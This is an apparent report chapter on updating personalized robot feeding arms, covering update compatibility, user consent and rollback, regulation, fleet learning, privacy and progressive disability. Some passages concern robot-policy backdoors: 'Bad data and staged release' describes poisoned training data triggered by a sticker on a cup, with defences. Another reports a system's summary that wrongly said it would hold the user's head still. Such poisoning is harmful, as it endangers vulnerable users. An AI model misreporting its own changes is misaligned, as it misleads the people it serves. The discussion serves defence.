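For the new weights in the potato update, the maker signs the test record, including the list of movements that should stay the same. Someone who didn't train the new version should also sign it. Ruth then sees what has changed and accepts or refuses the update. Although the update changes only what happens in the bowl, the therapist should first confirm that Ruth can swallow a full spoonful, because the old version often brought only half.

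### When a better version is harder to use

People learn where a machine tends to fail and watch it more closely there. An update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using an online game in which people sorted 150 objects as defective or not with advice from an AI assistant. Players could accept the advice, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 if it was wrong, or get the correct answer themselves for no reward. The assistant was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern that players could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares.

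Halfway through, the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. Players did better when the update only removed mistakes, but when it also introduced mistakes in new places, they did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to relearn the pattern of mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

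Suppose the old version of Ruth's policy gets 54 of 60 approaches right, and all six failures involve soup, when she watches the spoon closely. The new version gets 57 right, but its three failures all involve the cup, and she looks at her husband while she drinks. C, the share of the old version's successes that the new version also gets right, is high at 51/54, or 94%, even though the failures now happen when she isn't watching.

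Ordinary retraining can do much worse. In one of the paper's tests, a model for predicting hospital deaths improved when it trained on 5,000 examples instead of 200, yet it got 60% of the cases that the old model had got right wrong. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training error L:

L_new = L + λ · D

D counts errors only on cases the old version got right, and λ sets how much weight those errors get. A high λ makes the new version more predictable but can make it less accurate. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, fitted the penalty to individual users, which improved this trade-off by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for some people. For Ruth, the maker could give extra weight to errors in the movements she no longer watches.

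These experiments involved advice on a screen, and the effect could be worse with a robot that touches people. If Ruth has learned to finish swallowing while the arm pauses before her lips, an update that makes the motion smoother by removing the pause might bring food too early, even if it succeeds more often in tests.

Users adjust to an update in time, but Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that the danger is greatest just after it, while people are still relearning what the system does. He also points out that copies of one system can come to behave differently when sites update them separately. A carer who works with the same model of arm in another home may expect Ruth's to behave the same way, so the carer needs to know about updates too.

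### Telling Ruth what changed

The arm should tell Ruth about an update before the meal, in a sentence or two: "The spoon now digs deeper into potato. Everything else should feel the same. Say 'old spoon' to go back." A message on a screen isn't enough. During the FEAST study, users often forgot which settings they had chosen or which gesture the robot was waiting for. One couldn't check the screen while the wiper was at his mouth, and suggested putting a small display on the gripper or letting users ask the robot aloud.

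The message should come from the recorded change and the test measurements, because a language model's summary can be wrong. One FEAST user asked to signal that wiping was finished by holding his head still. The system reported that it would now "keep the user's head still" during wiping, which wrongly implied that the robot arm would restrain him.

Showing people both the old and new policies can help, but it matters which situations they see. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a simulated agent that collected colored balls and avoided lava. After each round, the system picked a new policy that better fitted the corrections. One group saw the old and new policies on the board they had just corrected, while another saw them on the board where the policies' scores differed most.

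When an update had made the policy worse overall, people who saw the corrected board recognized this only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw the biggest difference. The corrected board was misleading because the update was most likely to have helped there. Yet people who saw it rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

A third group received only a notice and had to accept every update. About one in three of their updates failed to improve the policy across all the boards. They also ended up with worse agents than the people who saw the biggest difference and could refuse, though the study doesn't separate the effect of seeing the difference from the effect of being able to refuse.

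Ruth should therefore see the new version scoop potato, and see the moments where the two versions differ most, which might involve the cup. The silent comparison described earlier could supply those moments. No single score captures what she wants, so the maker would have to choose the clips by differences in speed, path and distance. It should set that rule in advance, because otherwise it could pick only the clips that make the new version look good.

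### Refusing, delaying and going back

An update shouldn't install automatically when Ruth doesn't answer. She may be asleep, or her switch may have slipped out of reach. She should be able to wait until the weekend, when her husband is home, or refuse the update altogether without losing repairs or support.

The one exception is an old version that the maker discovers is dangerous. The maker may have to disable it, but must first make sure that the user has another way to eat and drink, such as an earlier safe version, a slower mode or an extra visit from a carer.

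Ruth also needs to be able to undo an update herself. Chatbot users have mostly had to wait for the company to do it. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes an update that OpenAI rolled back within days, acknowledging that changes to a model's personality could be distressing. If Ruth had to wait even three days, the arm would approach her face about 180 times in the meantime. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about new chatbot models, recommends keeping established models available during a transition where possible. Keeping old versions is easier for an arm whose update is a small adapter, since it can store dozens of them.

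Every press of Ruth's switch should stop the arm, which then moves to a safe position and asks whether to undo the update. A spoken "yes" confirms the rollback. If Ruth can't speak at that moment, the arm can read out "keep" and "go back" in turn, and she can press after the one she wants, then confirm it on a second reading. A single press shouldn't trigger the rollback because, at the error rates assumed earlier, spasms would undo the update about five times a day. Requiring two presses would still leave two or three accidental rollbacks a day if half of her accidental presses are followed by another.

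The rollback has to work without an internet connection or anyone's approval. It also has to restore everything from the old version, including its settings, movement scaling and failure-detector thresholds. The arm should switch versions only when it is holding nothing and is away from the user's face, and it should announce which version is now running.

### The law, and who answers for a bad correction

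The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the current machinery directive on January 20, 2027. It requires outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, according to a European Parliament summary. The certification company Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation doesn't define this behaviour, so it's unclear whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27 according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), moves the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk machinery into the machinery rules. The detailed requirements must apply from August 2, 2028, and the UK government expects few products to qualify at present, according to the Northern Irish Department for the Economy's *Published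 Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). In the United States, if the arm counts as a medical device, its maker can follow the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) and submit a plan describing which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has authorized the device with that plan, the changes it covers need no new submission, though other changes may still need one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

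Suppose spasms make Ruth press her switch during several slow bites. The system learns that she dislikes slow bites and speeds up the spoon, which later cuts her lip. Her presses caused the change, but the maker should be held responsible because it chose to train on presses, could have measured how many were accidental, and released the result.

The new EU machinery rules also make a manufacturer responsible for the compliance of any product it declares compliant. Someone else takes on the manufacturer's duties if they make a "substantial modification", roughly a change the manufacturer didn't plan that affects safety enough to require new protective measures. The manufacturer did plan for the robot to learn from corrections, so Ruth's presses wouldn't count. Even if they did, the regulation exempts non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use.

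A paid carer may not have that protection. If the carer installed an adapter from the internet and it made the arm dangerous, the carer could in principle take on the manufacturer's legal duties. The manufacturer should prevent this by having the arm accept only adapters that the manufacturer has signed.

These rules determine who must ensure that the arm is safe. Who must compensate Ruth for the injury to her lip is a separate legal question, and it could involve other people, such as a carer who confirmed a preference in her name or a remote operator who ignored an alarm. The arm should therefore record who approved each version and what information they had, and Ruth should have her own copy of that record.

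## Pooling corrections from many homes into shared updates

Suppose the maker has sold 1,000 arms like Ruth's, and a common type of mug slips in one of every 2,000 attempts to grasp it. Ruth's arm would record a slip about once a month, but the whole fleet would record about 30 a day. The maker could use those recordings to improve the grasp in every home, including those where the mug has never slipped. But an update built from many homes can also teach Ruth's arm other people's preferences and mistakes, and it can reveal her habits to them.

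### Sixteen robots and one shared policy

In fleet learning, robots attempt tasks and upload recordings, including any moments when a person took over. A central computer, called the learner, trains one policy on all the recordings and sends it to every robot, and the process repeats.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this loop on 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese company AGIBOT. The eight tasks were four kinds of grocery restocking, making tea, making juice, making cocktails and packing shoes. Before the loop began, the learner trained on 652 hours of recordings, about half of which were demonstrations. The rest were attempts by earlier policies and sessions in which people deliberately explored ways to fail.

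The robots then worked for four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of new data. Operators took over when they judged it necessary. The learner drew about half of each training batch from the old recordings and half from the new. It sent out a new version every 50 training steps, and each robot loaded it between attempts.

The only reward was 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing. To work out which earlier actions had helped, the learner trained a critic, a network that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action chunk *a* in situation *s*. The target for each estimate was

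y = r + γᴴ · Quantile_τ(V(s′))

where r is the reward during the chunk, s′ is the situation after it, H is the number of steps in the chunk, and γ is slightly below 1, so that later success is worth less. V(s′) is the range of values that the critic gives to the actions robots actually took in situations like s′. Suppose seven of ten stored actions have a value of 0.2 and three have a value of 0.9. Their average is 0.41, which hides the fact that a good action exists, while a quantile near the 90th percentile gives 0.9. The system uses a lower quantile when the values are widely spread, to avoid being too optimistic.

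The policy then moves toward

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy trained on demonstrations. If two movements were equally likely and the critic values them at 0.9 and 0.5, the better one rises to 55% at the paper's λ of 2. That is a small change, but a three-minute task has about 180 chunks. Flow-matching policies build each action in several steps, and training through all of them at once is unstable, so the method computes a separate correction for each step.

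| Training | Grocery tasks | Longer tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| RECAP, which favors recorded actions that did better than expected | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| *HG-DAgger*, with takeovers | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| This method, before the fleet started | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| This method, after four hours | 99% | 91% | 95% |

The live fleet accounts for the rise from 88% to 95%. The 95% combines two kinds of score: grocery attempts were marked pass or fail, while the longer tasks earned credit for each step, with half a point for a step that needed a second try. If a drink took six steps and each succeeded 91% of the time independently, the robot would complete only 57% of the drinks without a failed step.

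AGIBOT's announcement, *Learning while Deploying* (2026), opens with a robot making drinks in a customer's kitchen, but the paper reports no tests in homes. Wang and colleagues note that their method doesn't explicitly model safety. The reward also favors speed. With their discount factor (γ) of 0.9999 per step and 30 steps a second, a successful bite would be worth 0.97 after 10 seconds but 0.94 after 20. This would push a feeding arm to go faster, which is wrong for someone who has to eat slowly.

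### Scaling to 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a larger fleet whose operators first used demonstrations and takeovers to train a starting policy for each task. The fleet then improved without more of either, while operators only marked each attempt as a success or failure, reset the scene and watched for danger.

When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for the ten stretches with the most similar images and joint positions, then trains on those stretches more often. On a phone-packaging task with 16 robots, removing this search lowered success from 86.7% to 64.2%.

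| Task | Starting policy | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16) |
| Folding clothes | 85.8% | 83.3% (4) | 98.3% (16) |
| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% (2) | 97.5% (16) |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8) | 93.3% (32) |
| Packaging a phone | 79.2% | 50.8% (4) | 98.3% (96) |

The smallest fleet made the policy worse on every task, though the differences for flowers and clothes could easily be due to chance. On phone packaging, success was still only 70.8% with eight robots, then rose to 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32 and 95.0% with 64. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleets also had more data. The study can't show whether the improvement came from the variety of robots or the amount of data.

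Human corrections from a single robot did even more damage, lowering success from 15.8% to 0.8% on phone charging and from 63.3% to 1.7% on stool assembly. The paper suggests the policy may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. An arm trained only on corrections from Ruth's kitchen could have the same problem, which is a good reason to pool corrections across homes.

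All 96 robots were the same model and worked at one site, on tabletop tasks. The team tested each policy 120 times on two more robots of that model. The results are strong evidence that a policy can transfer between copies of a robot, but much weaker evidence about transfer between kitchens. The largest run produced 9,834 attempts in a day, and operators had to label the outcomes, which nobody does in Ruth's home.

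### When homes want different things

Pooling works well for grasps, which hardly depend on the user, but preferences can conflict. Suppose users in 60 homes want the spoon to approach from 12 centimeters to the right of the mouth, and users in 40 want it to approach from 12 centimeters to the left. If nothing in the policy's input distinguishes the homes, its behavior depends on how it learns.

| What training does | What every arm does | Approaches from a side the user didn't choose |
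|---|---|---|
| Averages the movements | Comes in 2.4 cm right of center | 100% |
| Copies the mix of movements | Picks the right side 60% of the time | 48% |
| Maximizes average approval | Always comes from the right | 40%, all in the same homes |

A simple policy trained on squared error in its actions averages the two sides, because 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 12 = 2.4. The spoon then comes almost straight at the face, which no user wanted. Flow-matching policies avoid this by reproducing the mix of left and right, so they get the side wrong about half the time. Always approaching from the right gives the best average score, so a maker that looked only at the fleet's average would choose that version, even though Ruth, who wants the left, would get the wrong side at every bite.

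### Separating what homes share from what they don't

The most direct remedy is to give the policy a user code *u* along with the observation *o*, so the same image can lead to different movements for different users. For a preference that people can name, *u* can be a setting such as "left". The system has to infer preferences that are harder to name, such as how the spoon should slow down, from a few corrections per person.

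Grouping similar users can help with that. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) sorts users into clusters by their preferences and trains one policy per cluster. In simulated walking and running tasks with sparse, noisy feedback, this did better than both a single shared policy and a separate policy for each user. Ruth would benefit from other people's corrections without being fed the way most users prefer. But she may not fit any cluster, since someone who prefers the same side may still need twice as long to swallow.

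Personalizing everything can also make results worse for some users. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) tested simulated drivers with conflicting preferences. A personalized method worked best for the driver who wanted speed and the one who preferred the right-hand lane. For the most cautious driver, who mainly wanted to avoid collisions, a single shared model of what people want did better than any personalized one. The paper suggests that the data contained too little variety for that preference. One user's data will also contain few examples of rare dangers, so pooling evidence about collisions makes sense even when comfort preferences are learned separately for each user.

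The maker can also keep a shared base policy for grasps and objects and give each home its own adapter. Improvements to the base then reach everyone, while Ruth's adapter keeps her preferences separate. This depends on keeping corrections about preferences out of the base's training data. If the maker also trains the base on corrections about which side the spoon goes on, the base learns the majority's choice, and each minority user's adapter has to undo it.

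Policy merging combines the weights of separately trained policies. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) describes a method intended to preserve each policy's skills while sending megabytes a day instead of terabytes of recordings. Merging could combine scooping learned in one home with pouring learned in another. It can't resolve conflicting corrections from different homes about the spoon, because the merged weights still don't distinguish between homes.

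### An old adapter on a new base

An adapter is a correction to a particular base policy, so improving the base can make the correction wrong. Suppose the old base stops the spoon 3 centimeters short of Ruth's lips, and her adapter adds those 3 centimeters. If the maker fixes the base but leaves her adapter unchanged, the spoon goes 3 centimeters too far.

Tests on language models show that this is a real risk. *ReLoRA* (2026) put old adapters on updated versions of an 8-billion-weight model and found that their performance depended on how the base had changed. Retraining each adapter was reliable but slow. It also requires the right data, which *LoRA-X* (2025), a study of image models, notes that users may no longer have. LoRA-X restricts its adapters to strengthening or weakening features the base already has, which makes them easier to move between related versions.

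Sometimes the old adapter won't fit the new base model at all. *Heirloom* (2026), a study of personal language models on phones, describes an upgrade in which the new base had fewer layers, most of them of a different type. Its method learns from the old personal model without keeping the user's labeled data. A robot could similarly use the frozen-copy method described earlier to train the new adapter to match Ruth's old policy on recorded meals. None of these papers tested a robot, though.

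The maker should therefore store Ruth's examples and write down her preferences in a form that doesn't depend on any network, such as "spoon from the left, stops 7 centimeters away, waits for an open mouth". Her arm should keep using the old base model until someone has fitted and tested an adapter for the new one.

### Whose corrections count

Users who correct the arm often will dominate a shared update. Suppose 90 homes each send ten corrections a day, and ten homes, where the user has difficulty pressing a switch, each send one. Those ten homes are 10% of the users but supply only 1.1% of the corrections. The users with the least movement, who may need the arm most, would have the least influence on the update. If the system also counts a lack of corrections as approval, these users will appear to be the most satisfied.

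Giving each home equal weight restores their share to 10%, but each of their corrections, including any accidental press, then counts ten times as much. Capping the weight of any one correction would help, and the maker could also gather more evidence by asking these users a few questions after meals. The maker should report results for the worst-served homes as well as the average.

Filters for bad data can also remove valid corrections from users with unusual needs. While training on takeovers, *Learning from Fleet Experience* left out the examples in each batch with the highest prediction errors, after finding that 5% to 10% had unusually high errors. The paper acknowledges that a high error doesn't prove that the person's action was wrong. With a feeding arm, the correction with the highest error might come from a slipped hand or from the one user who can turn their head in only one direction.

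### Bad data and staged release

A loose camera mount or a child playing with the controls can spoil the training data from one home, and pooling that data into a shared policy can spread the damage to every home. Someone could also corrupt the data on purpose through a backdoor attack, adding training examples that make the policy misbehave only when a trigger appears, such as a sticker on a cup. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that developers often fine-tune vision-language-action models on demonstrations from unvetted sources.

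If the learner averages weight changes from 100 homes, a home that sends a change 99 times the normal size has as much influence as all the others combined. The learner can cap the size of each change, and the maker can reject data from arms that fail a camera or calibration check. The maker should also record which homes contributed to each version, so that it can remove a bad source and retrain. These measures don't stop a small, carefully designed attack, which is another reason to keep the force stop and speed limits outside the policy.

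Wang and colleagues' system typically delivered a new version to a robot within 40 seconds. At that speed, Ruth's robot could switch to an untested policy between one bite and the next. A maker can collect data continuously, but each release needs the tests described earlier and should then go to a few homes at a time.

Suppose a new version injures someone on one approach in 10,000, and each robot makes about 60 approaches a day. If 1,000 homes install it at once, about six people will be hurt on the first day. If only 20 homes install it, there is a 57% chance of at least one injury in the first week. Releasing it to a few homes first greatly limits the harm, but a week without injuries doesn't show that the version is safe.

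The choice of homes also matters. If one user in 50 has strong spasms, 20 randomly chosen homes have a 67% chance of including no such user. The maker should look for volunteers with different bodies, seating and ways of giving corrections, and make sure that someone is with them at meals.

Li and colleagues also point out that robots running the same version can fail in the same way, and call for fleet-wide monitoring. If 1,000 arms stop holding cups on the same morning, there won't be enough carers to visit everyone, which makes the offline rollback described earlier even more important.

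### What a personal policy reveals

Deleting the recordings of Ruth's meals doesn't remove what the policy learned from them. Anyone with a copy of her policy could run it in front of a mannequin and see that it approaches from the left, stays within a narrow range of head positions and waits a long time between bites. That would reveal her habits and a good deal about her health.

Christie, Parekh and Losey, in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, describe this kind of leak. They note that an adapter gives no protection, because whoever obtains its weights also gets the behavior. Their method, PRoP, ties each person's behavior to a secret key, which could be a password. A small network turns the key into a list of numbers δ, which rescale the signals z inside one layer of the policy:

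z_next = f(W · diag(δ) · z + b)

W and b are the layer's usual weights, f is its activation function, and diag(δ) scales each signal by its own multiplier. Without a key, every multiplier is 1 and the layer works normally. Training rewards the user's preferred behavior when the key is right, and the ordinary behavior when the key is missing, random or slightly wrong. Training includes slightly wrong keys because an attacker could otherwise get closer to the right key one bit at a time.

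In simulations, PRoP leaked much less than the alternatives when one bit of a 128-bit key was wrong. In a test with 12 people, a robot arm assembled the sandwiches they ordered using each person's key, a random key and a key with one wrong bit. PRoP leaked significantly less about their orders than one of the two alternatives. It also had the best average score for making the right sandwich with each key, but it was not significantly better than both alternatives. The paper's 2025 version reports that one network could hold about 16 users' preferences before performance began to decline, so a fleet of 1,000 homes would need many such networks.

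These tests show that PRoP makes leaks less likely, but they don't rule out a successful attack. The sandwich study used 32-bit keys, of which there are about 4.3 billion. Someone with a copy of the network who could test 10,000 keys a second could try them all in about five days. PRoP also doesn't hide anything from whoever trains the policy, or from a carer who watches Ruth eat.

Using a face or voice as the key, as Christie and colleagues suggest, also carries a physical risk. If glare stopped the arm from recognizing Ruth, it would switch to the ordinary policy, which might require her to lean forward. The arm should not feed her until it has the right key, and her safety limits should apply even without it.

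### Keeping the recordings at home

PRoP protects what a finished policy reveals, while federated learning protects the recordings used to train it. The maker sends the shared policy to each home, and a computer there trains it on local data and sends back only the change in weights, Δₖ. The maker combines the changes, usually as

Δ = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · Δₖ

where nₖ is the number of examples in home k and N is the total. It adds Δ to the shared policy and starts another round. Weighting by nₖ again favors homes that send many corrections, so the maker may need to cap it.

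The case for doing this is strong for Ruth. *FedVLA* (2025) notes that fine-tuning data from people's homes often exposes private information, and her recordings would show her face while she eats. They would also be large, at about 16 gigabytes a day for 60 bites of 20 seconds each, assuming the data rate in the 96-robot study.

*An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that federated fine-tuning matched or came close to training on pooled recordings when the policy had strong pretraining. Policies with weak pretraining still did worse. Sending only adapters made each transfer smaller but required more rounds, and no more elaborate way of combining changes beat simple averaging. Sites differed more on real robots than in simulation, especially in the robots' actions.

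Weight changes can still reveal something about the data behind them. For this reason, *RoboFL* (2026), a system that shares only adaptation weights, makes no formal privacy guarantee. Secure aggregation would let the maker see only the combined change, and differential privacy would add enough random noise to limit what anyone could learn about one home. But secure aggregation makes it harder to find a home that sent a bad change, and the noise from differential privacy is most likely to hide needs that only a few users share.

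Federated learning also doesn't resolve the disagreement over which side the spoon goes on, because averaging weight changes from 60 homes that want it on the right and 40 that want it on the left still produces one policy for all of them. Ruth's preferences should stay on her own robot arm, in her settings and adapter. With her permission, the shared policy could still learn from recordings of the mugs slipping, provided they leave out her face.

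## Adapting again as the user's abilities change

Ruth's settings, adapter and stored meals describe her as she was when they were recorded, so they will go out of date if her condition is progressive. One FEAST participant could manage a particular movement but expected that to change, and told Jenamani and colleagues that they might want to "keep updating the robot with the progression of the disease". Others said their preferred way of controlling the robot would depend on their energy at that time of day.

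The main problem is that Ruth will need more from the arm as she loses the movement and speech she uses to correct it. Her old settings and corrections can become wrong just when it is hardest for her to point that out.

### What the arm has to make up for

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, also called motor neurone disease) destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Multiple sclerosis (MS) damages the brain and spinal cord, and muscular dystrophies weaken the muscles themselves.

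| Ability | A typical change | What the arm must do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | In Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the shoulder and elbow weaken before the hand | Bring food all the way to the mouth, perhaps still under finger control |
| Head and neck | In ALS, weak neck muscles can let the head drop | Find the mouth in its new position, and stop relying on a head switch |
| Speech | In ALS, speech slows and then becomes hard to understand | Accept another signal for "stop" and "yes" |
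| Fatigue | In MS, it usually builds up during the day | Ask for less effort at dinner than at breakfast |
| Chewing and swallowing | ALS can weaken the mouth and throat | Wait longer, stop at signs of trouble and alert a person |

### Measured rates of decline

Doctors often track ALS on a 48-point scale that covers speech, swallowing, movement and breathing. Vasta, Calvo and colleagues (2026) followed 2,222 people in northwestern Italy in *Pre-diagnostic ALSFRS-R slope provides limited incremental information*. Among those assessed six months after diagnosis, the median loss was 0.96 points a month, and the middle half lost between 0.43 and 1.93. Among those assessed at 18 months, the median was 0.78, but people with slower disease were more likely to have lived long enough for that assessment. *Estimating the minimum important difference in the ALSFRS-R-instrument* reports a loss of 0.58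 points a month and notes the same bias.

A person's past rate of decline poorly predicts their future rate. In Vasta and colleagues' data, the speed of decline before diagnosis explained only 6.1% of the variation in decline over the next six months, and 0.4% over 18 months. The total ALSFRS-R score doesn't show which abilities are declining, since functions decline at different and uneven rates within one person, according to *Enhancing ALS progression tracking with semi-supervised ALSFRS-R scores*.

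*Rate of speech decline in individuals with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, for example, modeled data from 166 people. For those whose disease began in the muscles of the mouth and throat (bulbar onset), speaking rate fell below 120 words a minute about 23 months after the first symptoms, and intelligibility fell below 85% at about 32 months. Most people whose disease began elsewhere in the body still had functional speech at 60 months.

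Duchenne muscular dystrophy progresses more slowly. Coratti, Pane and colleagues (2025), in *Upper limb progression in Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, found that 219 people lost an average of 7.81 points in three years on a 42-point test of arm function. Those who stopped walking during the study lost 11.62 points. Those who could no longer walk at the start scored 3.5 out of 12 for the shoulder but 10.7 out of 13 for the wrist and fingers. Someone with these scores may be unable to lift a spoon but still able to work a small joystick.

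MS causes steady decline as well as relapses, which are attacks from which people can partly or fully recover. *Progression independent of relapse activity in relapsing multiple sclerosis* covers 16,130 people followed for an average of almost 12 years. Of 16,731 confirmed increases in disability, 12,175 (73%) happened without a relapse. About 43% of the increases linked to a relapse later improved, compared with 27% of the others. *Outcome measures assisting treatment optimization in multiple sclerosis* reports that most recovery of hand function after a relapse happens within two months, though some people improve for up to a year. A robot setting changed during a relapse therefore needs a review date.

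Fatigue also varies within a day. Powell, Liossi and colleagues (2017), in *Tracking daily fatigue fluctuations in multiple sclerosis*, asked 38 people with relapsing MS to rate their fatigue from 0 to 10 six times a day. Moment-to-moment changes accounted for 35.2% of the variation, day-to-day changes for 8.2%, and differences between people for the rest. On average, fatigue rose by about 2 points between 10 am and 6 pm. Sharma, Braley and colleagues (2025), in *Determining minimal clinically important differences in ecological momentary assessment measures of fatigue*, estimate that a change of 0.75 to 1.30 in someone's average rating is enough to matter. Comparing a week of breakfasts with a week of dinners could therefore suggest a serious decline in a user whose condition hadn't changed.

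### How a learning system misreads decline

Suppose Ruth has always taken the spoon from the left. In June she starts pressing her switch when it comes from that side, because turning that far now hurts. A system that learns preferences from corrections could treat this as a dislike of the left side and switch to the right. But she can turn even less to the right, and the spoon would again come between her and her husband. She needs the spoon to keep coming from the left but stop closer to the middle.

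A decline in the user's abilities can also look like satisfaction with the robot. At the rates assumed earlier, Ruth presses her switch about 10 times a day, and about half of those presses are accidental. If she becomes too weak to flag more than 30% of the approaches she dislikes, the total falls to about 7. Even if the arm then became twice as bad, with 12 unwanted approaches a day, she would press only about 8 times, so the arm would appear from the log to have improved.

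Old training data creates another problem. The meals stored for experience replay may show Ruth turning her head farther than she now can. Each update would then pull the arm back toward a position she can't reach. One remedy is to give older examples less weight:

w = 0.5^(age / h)

With a half-life h of three months, a six-month-old example counts a quarter as much as a new one. That makes sense for head positions, but not for Ruth's wish to see her husband at dinner, which may last for years. The system should store measurements of her body separately from her preferences, let the measurements expire, and keep the preferences until she changes them.

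Fixed settings go out of date too. FEAST accepts a face only within a zone based on the user's range of motion, and stops if it detects one elsewhere. This prevents the robot from trying to feed a carer standing behind the user, but it could also stop the robot from feeding Ruth if her head began to drop.

Gesture detectors have a similar weakness. Jenamani and colleagues had three people without mobility limitations imitate restricted head and face movements. On the recorded examples, the detectors had an F1 score of 0.90 with thresholds fitted to each person and 0.63 without. A detector fitted to how wide Ruth could open her mouth last year may gradually lose that advantage.

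### Detecting a slow loss of head rotation

Suppose the arm's camera measures how far Ruth comfortably turns her head at breakfast. The reading varies by 6 degrees from day to day (one standard deviation), and her true range falls by 1 degree a month. An average of 30 readings has a standard error of 6/√30, or about 1.1 degrees. The standard error of the difference between two monthly averages is

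√(1.1² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.55 degrees

Her range falls by 3 degrees, or about 1.9 standard errors, between the first month and the fourth. If the system raises an alarm whenever it measures a drop of at least 3 degrees, it has only about a 50% chance of detecting the decline by the fourth month, because random variation is as likely to shrink the measured drop as to enlarge it. If her range were stable, the same comparison would cause a false alarm about 3% of the time. By the seventh month, the drop is 6 degrees and the system would almost certainly detect it.

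Fitting a line through all 120 readings raises the signal slightly, to about 2.1 standard errors, but both calculations assume that the days are independent. If a cold or a week of poor sleep makes neighboring days similar, so that 30 readings carry only as much information as 10 independent ones, the monthly comparison falls to 1.1 standard errors.

The time of day matters as much as the number of readings. If Ruth turns 3 degrees less when she is tired, and the later readings are taken at dinner, the system will find a 3-degree decline that hasn't happened. A change in the seat or the camera could cause the same error.

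| Likely cause | What the readings would show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Worse later in the day, better after rest | Use an easier setting for that meal |
| Relapse | A drop over days or weeks at every hour | Call her doctor, and set a review date for any change |
| Steady decline | A slow drop at every hour over months | Reassess her limits |
| New preference | The same range when tested, but different choices at meals | Ask her |
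| Moved seat or camera | A sudden shift in every reading | Check the equipment |

### Acting early and acting late

Waiting for firm evidence has drawbacks. At the median rate, a person with newly diagnosed ALS would lose about 4 points on the 48-point scale in four months, and a quarter of people would lose nearly 8 or more. According to *Measuring Treatment Response in Progressive Multiple Sclerosis*, establishing a decline in hand function with a pegboard test takes at least three months. That may suit a clinical trial, but Ruth could make more than 5,000 painful head turns in that time.

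Acting too early can also harm her by removing a movement she can still make and wants to use. If *p* is the probability that the decline is real, it is worth acting when

p > C_early / (C_early + C_late)

where C_early is the cost of an unnecessary change and C_late is the cost of missing a necessary one. Stopping the spoon 5 degrees closer to the middle is easy to reverse. If an unnecessary change costs 1 and a month of neck pain costs 9, the arm should offer the change once the probability reaches 10%. Placing food inside Ruth's mouth is more intrusive, so if the two costs were 6 and 4, it should wait until the probability reaches 60%.

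These costs are invented, and Ruth should set the real ones. Before it has enough data to be sure, the arm can also ask her something like "Would you like the spoon closer to the middle?"

### Reassessment and automatic adjustment

An occupational therapist can test Ruth's reach, posture and head movement directly, and can notice pain that a camera would miss. But if the therapist visits every three months, someone declining at the median rate for ALS would lose about 3 points between visits. Since past decline predicts so little, the therapist can't safely leave a longer gap just because the last few months were stable. The therapist should visit sooner after a fall, a relapse or a sudden change in the arm's readings.

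Between visits, the arm could make small adjustments. The way people already use other devices may provide useful signals without extra tests. *The Use of Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics* found that typing speed explained 42% of the variation in pegboard results among 98 people with MS, and that a person's results tended to worsen when their typing slowed. Nejati Javaremi and Argall found that people with spinal cord injuries gave commands more often (correlation 0.42) and less smoothly (−0.37) when they found a task hard. These links are too weak to diagnose decline, but a change in such signals could be a reason to ask the user about it.

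Automatic adjustment should only make a movement easier, such as by reducing how far Ruth must turn her head for the spoon, and the total change should be limited. If the limit were 5 degrees between visits, ten half-degree changes would reach it, and any further change would have to wait for the therapist. The arm should never respond to Ruth becoming weaker by increasing its speed or force.

If the arm requires smaller turns, the camera stops recording larger ones. This can look like further decline, and the arm might then require even less. Occasionally inviting Ruth to turn as far as is comfortable, outside a meal, would show what she can still do.

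### Changing the input before it fails

A new input device takes time to learn, so the switch has to start while the old device still works. *Communication Support for People with ALS* recommends referral for a communication device when speaking rate falls to 125 words a minute, compared with about 190 for adults without a disability. Once speech becomes hard to understand, it often deteriorates too quickly to arrange a replacement. In modeling, speech slows about nine months before it becomes less intelligible, which leaves some time to prepare. A test of how quickly someone can repeat syllables may give more time. In *Predicting Speech Intelligibility Decline in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, people who later declined fast already did worse on this test about six months before speech symptoms.

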